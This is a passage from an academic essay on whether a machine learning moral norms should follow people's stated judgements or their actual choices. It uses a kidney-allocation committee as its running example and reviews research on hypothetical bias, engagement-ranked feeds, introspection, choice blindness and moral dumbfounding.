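Even so, it is striking that people's answers about lives had any relation to their choices about dollars four years later. This suggests that imagined choices reflect something fairly stable about a person, although it may be closer to carefulness and attention than to a moral theory. People with higher scores for cognitive reflection were more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout and less likely to cause needless losses. But the earlier answers still predicted the later choices after Dickinson controlled for those scores, so cognitive reflection can't be the whole explanation.

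Personality again predicted imagined choices better than real ones. People who scored higher on traits such as psychopathy and sadism had made more harmful choices in the earlier questionnaire, but they did not do so with real money. The two sets of dilemmas involved very different losses, so Dickinson's data can't show whether average answers shift when a choice becomes real. A dollar is also a very small stake. Dickinson calls the results of the research with mice mixed, and cites a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group and Plunkett and Greene's criticism.

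### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the first kind of gap for much longer. They often need to know how much people value something that has no price, such as a wetland, so they ask people what they would pay to protect it. Researchers check these answers against what people pay when they actually have to. The difference is called hypothetical bias, and people usually overstate what they would pay.

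Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay vary with the studies included. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) found that people overstated what they would pay or accept by a factor of about three on average, and by less for private goods than for public ones. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) was limited to 28 studies that used the same method to obtain hypothetical and actual amounts. The median ratio was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay £13.50 for something they would actually pay £10 for, but a few comparisons had far higher ratios. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%, which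 was larger for expensive and specialist products.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods overstated what people would pay by more than asking them for an amount did. In one indirect method, people choose between products with different features and prices, and researchers calculate from those choices what each feature is worth to them. Researchers infer weights from choices between pairs of kidney patients in a similar way, but a result about shopping may not carry over to transplants.

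Hypothetical bias varies from one thing to another, so it can change the order of a person's priorities, and a learner can't correct it by dividing every answer by 1.35. Suppose someone says she would pay £27 to protect a wetland and £12 for a mug. If people overstate what they would pay by a factor of 3 for wetlands and 1.2 for mugs, she would really pay £9 for the wetland and £10 for the mug. Similarly, if people answering kidney questionnaires overstated the importance of waiting time more than that of years gained, the ratio between the two weights would be wrong.

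These ratios describe averages. In many of the studies, one group said what they would pay and a different group actually paid, so the results can't show whether the people who named the highest amounts would also have paid the most.

### Which choices show the largest gaps

The most consistent gaps appear when doing the right thing means giving something up. People say they would give up more money to spare someone an electric shock than they actually do, and they say they would pay more for goods than they actually pay. Their answers usually make them look better than their choices do. The gap seems to be larger for public goods, where people may also name a high figure to express approval.

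Even when people have nothing to lose by a choice, their average real and imagined choices can differ. In the table of mice and meals, the differences range from 11 to 24 percentage points. Their direction depends on the situation, so a learner can't correct for them without real choices of a similar kind. In these cases, a person's imagined choice seems to predict their real one, but only weakly.

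The kidney committee is closer to the second kind of case, because its members gain nothing from choosing Daniel over Ruth. Unlike all these participants, though, they have made such decisions before. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge imagined dilemmas because they have never been in a similar situation. If that is right, a transplant surgeon's answers about described patients should predict her votes better than a student's answers about trolleys predict what he does to a mouse. Members of the public answered most of the kidney questionnaires, and their answers would then be a poorer guide to what they would do on a real committee.

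## When people act against what they say is right, which should a learner follow?

Even if a hospital could predict every vote its kidney committee would cast, it would still have to decide whether a machine should copy those votes. Suppose again that the members all say waiting time should come first but choose parents, this time in 15 of 20 cases over a year. That record is a good reason to predict that the next vote will go to the parent, but it alone gives a machine that allocates kidneys no reason to choose the parent.

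*Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of methods for eliciting preferences, makes a similar point about economists who equate preferences with choices. On that view, the values they estimate from people's choices only help to predict more choices. They don't show what people ought to choose, just as a physics formula that predicts the path of a falling leaf doesn't show that the leaf ought to fall that way.

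If the hospital wants the machine to act on the members' norms, the reason their statements and votes differ determines which have more authority.

### Causes of the gap

| Cause | What happened on the committee | What the learner should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will or habit | Members think waiting should come first, but give in when someone describes a patient's children | The judgement |
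| Wishing to look good | They wrote "waiting time" because it sounds impartial | The conduct |
| Lack of experience | They filled in the form before their first meeting and guessed wrongly how real cases would strike them | The conduct |
| Facts missing from the description | The form didn't mention that patients who wait longest are often the frailest | Both, each for the kind of case it was about |
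| A change of mind | After a debate in June, they came to think that children matter more | The later view |

The learner should follow the members' votes over their forms only when the votes are better evidence of what the members think is right. A member who wrote "waiting time" on her form to sound impartial still has a norm of her own, and her votes probably reflect it better than the form does.

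The table simplifies some of these cases. Members may also want to look good when they vote in front of their colleagues, so their answers on an anonymous form could be more honest. Experience can distort a judgement as well as improve it. A member who has met Daniel's children understands better what his death would do to them, but she has met nobody who would miss Ruth.

People can also change their minds for better or worse reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that models of preferences usually treat all changes as equally valid, because they leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others. The machine should follow the committee's later view if new survival figures persuaded the members, but it has less reason to if a forceful new chair wore them down. The machine might even have caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly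 construct their preferences through interaction, so a system can get people to comply by shaping what they want. If the machine recommends parents all year and the members come to favour parents, it shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation that it was right.

### The case for conduct

People give something up when they make a real choice, but not when they write "waiting time should come first" on a form. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that this kind of reason has usually led economists to trust choices more than statements. What people say may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. People can also find it hard to put what they want into words. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed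 their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions.

How people spend their money is better evidence of what they want than of what they think is right. If someone pays £10 for a mug, she probably wants the mug. But the people who kept their money instead of sparing someone a shock may still have thought they ought to give it up, so their choices show only how much they were willing to pay to do what they thought was right.

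A kidney committee member who votes for Daniel risks nothing herself, except perhaps an awkward moment with a colleague. Her vote may still deserve more weight than her questionnaire answers, but only because she thinks harder when a life depends on her decision.

### When choices don't show what people value

Economists have their own reasons for doubting choices. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears et al., 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which are a person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: the choice is passive, the options are complex, the person has little experience, someone is marketing the options, or the costs and benefits arrive at different times. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites this paper for the related point that people may act against their values because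 their surroundings constrain them or because they are trading one value for another.

A person's interests aren't the same as her judgement about what ought to be done, but most of these conditions could also make a committee member's vote differ from her judgement. The committee might passively approve whichever patient the software lists first. The files might be too complex to compare in ten minutes. A surgeon might in effect market her own patient.

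Organ donor registration shows how little a passive choice can reveal. Some countries register people as donors unless they opt out, and others register only those who opt in. People tend to stay with the default, possibly because they take it as a recommendation from experts. *Nudging to donate organs* shows that even if this is the reason, some people may have no settled preference and follow the advice, while others may prefer whatever the policymakers prefer. An observer who sees only a name on the register can't tell which kind of person it belongs to.

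Correcting for people's biases may not reveal their underlying preferences. *Be Happy*, a review of public policy on well-being, reports a critic's worry that there may be too many biases for anyone to identify these "true" preferences. The committee's observer would face the same difficulty because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, votes alone can't show which influences on them are biases.

### Impulsive choices

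Suppose you're at a party and have eaten almost a whole bowl of crisps. You may love crisps, or you may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl, so the host can't tell from that alone whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain what can go wrong when online platforms learn from behaviour.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Each post is worth v on average to the thoughtful self until she has had enough, and takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each post, there is a probability q that she still wants more. The probability that a post hooks the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues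 call "moreishness". If she visits the platform at all, then on average:

Posts read = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wanted to read and the second covers those she read after she'd had enough.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She reads five posts and gains 10. Then the platform changes its selection, and she reads nine. If the new posts hold her interest for longer (q rises to about 0.89), her gain rises to 18. If they are only more moreish (p rises to 0.8), it falls to 6. The platform records nine posts either way. If it keeps making the posts more moreish, she will read up to 15, at which point her gain is zero. Beyond that she stops visiting, so the number of posts the platform records is highest just before she quits.

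The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, and it fails because it assumes that people do what they want. But Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for crisps, but less obvious for a committee member who has always defended a strict rule about waiting time and feels a sudden pity for a young father. Her pity may be an impulse to resist or the first sign that her rule leaves something out.

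Impulsive choices aren't always bad. If guests eat salad on impulse, the host can safely refill the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey their users to find out which kind of content the platforms have. If a user says she wanted to read five posts and the platform's records show she read nine, the four extra posts imply that p is 0.8.

### Feeds ranked by clicks and by answers

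Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what a platform infers from their behaviour. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting which ones the user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

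The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
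| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users liked the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more overall, and they liked the political ones less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so collected. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Nobody used this feed, and the algorithm had picked about half the tweets available for it, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results.

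These answers also report what users wanted to see, which can differ from what they think is right. Someone can want to hear only from her own side and still think she ought to hear from the other. Milli and colleagues cite a survey that came closer to asking for a normative judgement, in which American adults said platforms amplify hostile and emotional content but shouldn't. For a learner interested in norms, that survey is more relevant than the ratings of individual tweets.

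A newer study suggests that some kinds of behavior match people's stated values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts from those accounts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against those values (−0.15).

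People's likes and reposts also matched their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The researchers haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

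If they are right, many of these users weren't acting against their values. Someone who argues with a racist post is acting on her values, and the algorithm wrongly counts the argument as interest. An observer of the kidney committee could make the same mistake. If members spent hours arguing that a patient's criminal record shouldn't matter, the observer could take the time spent on it as a sign that they think it should.

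### From what people do to what they ought to do

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim and colleagues object to deriving norms from behaviour at all, on the principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be done. The committee chose parents 15 times out of 20, but it doesn't follow that it ought to have. Kim and colleagues accept that the argument becomes valid if one adds the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what, but they ask what facts could justify that premise.

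Kim and colleagues add that people often break norms they sincerely hold, which researchers call "bounded ethicality". A manager who believes in equal treatment may still rate women's applications lower without noticing. People also favour their own group, judge in their own interest, and overlook misconduct when noticing it would be inconvenient. A machine that learned from such a manager's decisions would learn the prejudice but not the belief in equality. In their proposed system, ethical theory supplies the principles, and observation supplies only the facts needed to apply them, which can include facts about what people value.

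Questionnaire answers, like votes, are facts about people, so whichever evidence the hospital uses, it also needs a premise about what the machine should do. The two obvious candidates are that the machine should do what the members do, and that it should do what they sincerely think is right. The second is easier to defend, because the members themselves would reject the first whenever they regretted a vote. It also lets the learner use votes as evidence, as long as they help to show what the members think.

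### Limits set in advance

The members' sincere beliefs about what is right may still be wrong. Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a machine that gets its norms entirely from other people has true moral beliefs only if it is lucky with its data. He wants designers to first give it some basic moral principles, such as one against harming others, and have it check what it learns against them. When such a machine reads a hateful post, it can learn that some people hold the view expressed there without adopting it.

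Olson bases a test of this on research in developmental psychology showing that even young children tend to treat moral rules as less dependent on authority than conventions. Olson would train a machine on ordinary examples of right and wrong, then on the same examples with the verdicts reversed, including "you should hit others with a bat". The machine should change its beliefs about conventions but keep its moral beliefs. A machine observing the kidney committee could learn that the members discuss patients in alphabetical order, and drop this belief if the practice changed. But it should not learn to take race into account, however many votes it sees against patients of one race.

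Olson also raises an objection to his own proposal. The programmers who choose the principles are people too, so the machine may just be giving their judgment more weight than everyone else's. He replies that the principles should be very abstract, so they depend less on one society's outlook, but he takes the objection seriously. Abstract principles also leave a lot undecided. A rule against harming people doesn't settle whether Daniel or Ruth should get the kidney, since either choice leaves the other on dialysis. Such principles can stop a machine from learning the worst lessons, but they don't determine whether it should follow the members' forms or their votes when the two disagree about waiting time.

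### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that stated and revealed preferences are both the wrong target for a learner. A preference only ranks one option above another. The ranking can mean that someone tends to choose the higher-ranked option, likes it, or judges it better overall, and it doesn't show why. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a learner that has only the rankings is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse.

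Preferences can be consistent and still be unacceptable. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, is mostly about how to satisfy preferences, not which ones to have. By its standards, a committee that always favoured patients of its own religion could be rational.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that a machine should follow normative standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. For the kidney machine, patients, families and staff would work out what a fair allocator owes to the people on the list. The members' own preferences would then matter much less. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can be adequate for a narrow task if people are willing to weigh the relevant values against one another. Allocating kidneys may be such a task.

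Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but argue that negotiation doesn't solve the problem. If the people negotiating hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty was "never justifiable". They consider such attitudes a rational response to corrupt institutions, but think that a machine that adopted them would help keep the institutions corrupt. They would require every system to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, whatever people prefer. They answer the charge that this list is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each item has an external check, such as whether a claim is true.

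Their reply is convincing about bribes, but no external check can establish whether six years of waiting should outweigh ten extra years of life. Kazeev and Phan leave trade-offs like this to people's differing values, so someone still has to find out what people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism is also weaker against a questionnaire that asks who should get the kidney and why, because it collects people's judgements and their reasons. And people can break a standard after negotiating it, which would leave the machine to interpret another gap between what they say and what they do.

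### Asking the committee

The observer can't tell from the 15 votes for parents alone what caused them, but she can ask the members about them. She meets each member privately and asks four questions. Did the form leave out anything that mattered in these cases? Would you fill it in the same way today? Do you think these votes were right? Would you support a rule requiring the committee to put waiting time first?

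The surgeon says that most of the longest-waiting patients had become too frail to benefit much, and the form did not cover frailty. Neither his form nor his votes were wrong. The machine should include frailty as a factor and, among equally fit patients, put those who have waited longest first.

The nurse would fill in the form differently now. In the spring she read about what happens to children whose parents stay on dialysis, and it convinced her that dependants should count for more. The machine has her reason for the change and should follow her later view.

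The machine should follow what the social worker wrote on the form, because she thinks her votes were wrong. She finds it hard to vote against a parent when the file contains a photograph of the children, and she would welcome a binding rule.

The administrator also says the votes were wrong, but he doesn't want the rule. The observer asks which exceptions he has in mind, and he can't name any. He may have written "waiting time" because it sounded fair, in which case his votes are the better guide. But he may just dislike binding rules, so the machine should treat this conclusion as tentative.

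A learner that saw only the tally would have concluded that all four members put children before waiting time. After the interviews, it would be confident of that only for the nurse. But the interviews are reliable only if the members know why they voted as they did, and the social worker could be mistaken about the photographs.

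## Do people know the reasons they acted on?

The social worker blamed the photographs for her votes. She may be right, but people can be confident and sincere about why they made a decision and still be wrong. This can happen whether they give their reasons in an interview or on a questionnaire.

### Causes and justifications

A causal reason is whatever made the difference to a decision, and a justifying reason is what the person would offer to defend it. If the social worker is right, photographs caused her votes, but she would never defend a vote by saying that the file contained a photograph. A machine that learns norms mainly needs justifying reasons, because its task is to find out what people think ought to settle a case. If it learned from the photographs instead, it would favour families who sent them in.

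The learner still can't ignore what caused a vote. Suppose a member says she chose Daniel because he would gain more years, but she wouldn't have chosen him if he had no children. If she would still choose the patient who gains more years when that patient has no children, the learner can use her reason, even though it didn't cause her vote. If she would choose the other patient, her reason is a rationalisation, and the learner will conclude too much from it, as it would from any reason that omits a necessary factor. The cause also determines whether a vote is evidence of someone's norms at all, as the social worker's votes for parents showed.

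Most experiments test whether people know what caused their decisions, because a researcher can find a cause by changing one thing and seeing whether the decisions change, but can't check a justification that way.

### Influences people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

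In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" instead. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pair, and the reasons they gave may have been the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson accept that other causes may often have mattered more than the ones they were studying, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

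People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

Sometimes people reverse cause and effect. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other but had the same accent, appearance and mannerisms in both. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and said this had made them like him less, when in fact they found his accent irritating because they disliked him. Similarly, a kidney committee member who disliked a patient might come to see his family support as weak, then sincerely give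 that as her reason for rejecting him.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they did something, they work out a plausible cause rather than consult a memory of what happened in their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor. The researchers varied five features, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated her on four qualities and reported how each feature had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such features would influence them.

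| Quality | Correlation of the women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of the women's reports with the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the women and the outsiders were accurate about intelligence, which suggests that both groups relied on common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent. Each correlation compares averages for only five features, so the three low figures in the middle column are very imprecise.

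Some of these errors matter more than others to a learner of norms. Hardly anyone would justify a choice by where the stockings lay on a table, so people who miss that influence haven't left out a reason they would endorse. The errors about the crib and the accent are more worrying, because people claimed to be influenced by something that could pass as a good reason, and a learner would give it weight.

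### Defending an answer they never gave

In research on choice blindness, the experimenter secretly changes a person's choice, then asks her to explain it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. In their explanations, some praised features that only the rejected face had.

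Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half saw general principles and the rest saw current controversies. Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them. By then, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off the page, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed.

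Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements about current issues, counting those they only said afterwards had seemed wrong. But 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen an end of the scale, 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions noticed no more of the reversals than anyone else.

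Hall and colleagues consider whether these people had no real opinions or the survey failed to measure them, but are reluctant to accept either explanation because both would discredit a great deal of survey research. People may instead have trusted the paper more than their memory of filling it in, and defended the answers they believed they had given as best they could. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. *Magic on the Menu* notes that the original trick with faces works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, which might mean that trust in the experimenter plays a part.

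On that reading, the survey doesn't show that people were ignorant of the reasons for their original answers, because the experimenter asked them to explain different answers. It does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone held the view beforehand. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the ratings and estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated with the ratings on the page at least as strongly for the reversed statements (0.71) as for the unchanged ones (0.59).

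A learner could cause the same problem by accident. If it recorded a member's vote for Ruth as a vote for Daniel and asked the member to explain it, she might give a good argument for Daniel. The mistake could even change her mind. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can come to like a rejected option more after an unnoticed swap. Asking her to state her vote again before explaining it would be safer.

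### Judgements without reasons

Moral dumbfounding means stubbornly holding on to a moral judgement without being able to give reasons for it. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about Julie and Mark, an invented brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, the interviewer pointed out that nobody was harmed. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students approved at first and 32% at the end. The rest still disapproved, and Haidt wrote that many people end up saying they can't explain why.

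Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons only afterwards. *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a description of a further study, in which a distracting task did not change people's judgements but left them dumbfounded more often. This fits the idea that judging and finding reasons are separate processes. If Haidt is right, a learner that requires a reason for every judgement will sometimes get one that the person has just made up.

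Royzman and colleagues argue that most people did have reasons, but that the interview discouraged people from giving them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable it was that the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences, and the average rating was 20 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had, and 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. Of those 21, 15 agreed with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, yet none believed that the act would have no bad consequences.

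Ten students had also said that incest breaks a moral rule, a reason that the absence of harm does not refute. Seven of them later said they were dumbfounded, after the interviewer insisted that the act was harmless. When the researchers pointed out such inconsistencies, most of the students said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove, because they believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had said the act wasn't OK. In interviews, one changed her judgement of the act, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept both his disapproval and his principle without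 reconciling them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

That figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because by their standard only the four who said the act wasn't OK could have qualified. Their test also counts a belief in harm as a reason even if people formed it because they already disapproved. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that people sincerely hold such beliefs. That reply is mostly adequate for a learner of norms, since a reason can justify a judgement without coming before it. But sincerely holding a belief doesn't show that it caused the judgement.

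McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried to measure dumbfounding more systematically in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, partly because nobody had directly replicated the original study. In two of their studies, the rates were 20% and 16%. Including people who only repeated that the act was wrong raised them to 32% and 24%. The rates also depended on whether people answered an interviewer or a computer. So dumbfounding probably occurs, but much less often than in the original interviews, where the rate was 68%.

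Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgement of someone's character than when justifying a judgement of a harmless but offensive act. Some people who can't say what is wrong with an act may be thinking about what sort of person would do it.

### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report what they were paying attention to, but not processes they never attended to. Whatever someone is attending to is in short-term memory. If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you can report reaching 315 on the way, because you had to keep it in mind. You can't report how you add 3 and 4, because the answer just comes. Similarly, a committee member who weighed Daniel's children against Ruth's wait can say so, but she can't report how the patient at the top of the list came to seem the stronger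 candidate.

Ericsson and Simon think that many of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were about things that had never been in people's memories. For example, a woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee had never rated the same applicant without the spill, so, like the outsiders, she could only guess what that rating would have been.

People do much better when they report what they are about to do. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, participants sorted cards and stated the rule they were using each time. A reanalysis found that they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is an easy test, since people naturally follow a rule they have just stated, but the result is evidence against the idea that explanations are unrelated to behaviour.

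The wording of a question affects how much the answer can prove. If the observer asks, "Did you consider Daniel's children?", a member can say yes because it sounds right. If the observer asks only what she was thinking and she mentions the children herself, the answer is better evidence that she had them in mind. If she doesn't mention them, that proves little, because people can leave out things they considered.

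Practice makes the steps of a decision harder to report. In one study of learning word pairs, people who kept practising after they had mastered the list were less likely to mention the words they had used to link each pair. A surgeon who has judged 300 kidney patients may be worse at describing how she decides than someone who joined the committee last month, even if her votes are more consistent. A questionnaire respondent could have the same difficulty by her sixtieth pair of patients.

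### Stated weights and fitted weights

Researchers can also fit weights to someone's decisions, which psychologists call judgement analysis, and compare those weights with the ones she says she used. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe judgement analysis in *Noise and SJT* as a way to reveal the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgements.

Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review of studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, that compared the weights people said they gave each factor with the weights fitted to their judgments. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some correspondence too. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these professionals had learned in training how much each factor should count, and could have recited the weights before seeing any cases. That is a fair objection to treating the results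 as evidence of introspection. But for learning what people think is right, it doesn't matter if a doctor is reciting a rule, as long as she accepts and follows it.

Such comparisons can also underestimate how well people know their own reasons. Beckstead criticises researchers who conclude that someone ignored a feature because its fitted weight was not statistically significant. With only 30 decisions, a real but modest influence could easily miss significance, and a person who correctly reported it would look mistaken. A weighted sum may also be the wrong model of how the person decides. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that stated weights predicted much the same judgements as fitted ones when people's stated policies were close to a weighted sum.

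Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for people who use shortcuts instead. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each participant's choices and found that only 40% had used an ordinary weighted sum.

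They also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out her weights and shortcuts, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of people's own reports with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation of observers' reports with fitted weights | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
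| People who reported their exact method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Some people had an easy task because they used only one attribute, but excluding them still left correlations of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the scientists' average guess was 0.44.

Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people show self-knowledge only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's. By that test, these participants had some self-knowledge. The results don't contradict the stocking study, because the tasks were so different. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas the influence in the stocking study was something nobody would think to consider. Together, the studies suggest that people often know how they weigh the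 features described to them but are poor at noticing other influences.

The kidney questionnaires also present two options with a list of features, so respondents may report how much each feature mattered to them about as accurately as the people choosing homes did. But Morris and colleagues didn't study moral choices, and they warn that people may not know about their social biases or may want to hide them. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither experience with the type of choice nor people's ratings of their own insight predicted accuracy, so a hospital couldn't identify the reliable respondents by asking them how well they understand their own choices.

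### When to ask

The same question draws on different memories depending on when someone asks it.

| When the person reports | What she can draw on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| While deciding | What she is attending to now | She falls silent when the decision gets hard |
| Immediately afterwards | What is left in short-term memory, which also helps her recall the rest | Another task has already displaced it |
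| Weeks later | Fragments in long-term memory, and general beliefs about how she decides | She fills the gaps with what seems plausible |

Nisbett and Wilson say that most people in the studies they reviewed explained themselves almost at once, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon say the delay was usually long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory. Both could be right, since a few seconds of a demanding task can displace what someone was just thinking about. For someone on a kidney committee, opening the next patient's file would probably displace their thoughts about the last one.

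According to Nisbett and Wilson, people give more stereotyped explanations after longer delays because they forget what was particular to the occasion. After three weeks and 20 more patients, a member may mix up Daniel's case with someone else's. If she says, "I always look at how long they've waited," she may be describing how she sees herself in general rather than what happened that morning.

How strongly people favour an option also changes. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* discusses the tendency to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect is greatest during the decision and has partly faded by the time people rate the options again. A member who later describes Daniel and Ruth as almost equal may have seen a clear difference between them when she voted.

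Delay matters less when the observer is asking about justifying reasons. If the observer wants to know whether Daniel's children are a good reason to choose him, a member can answer a month later, perhaps better than she could in the meeting. But by then she can't reliably say whether she was thinking about them when she voted. The observer should ask straight after the vote what she had in mind, and wait to ask whether it was a good reason until she has had time to reflect.

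### Forms and meetings

These findings favour questioning people over only watching them, if the questions are about a particular decision and come soon after it. Observers who studied 100 of a participant's choices still knew less about her weights than she did. People's reports are probably most useful when there are few decisions to learn from. A program can estimate most of the weights from 100 well-designed choices without asking, but a committee may make only a few dozen decisions a year.

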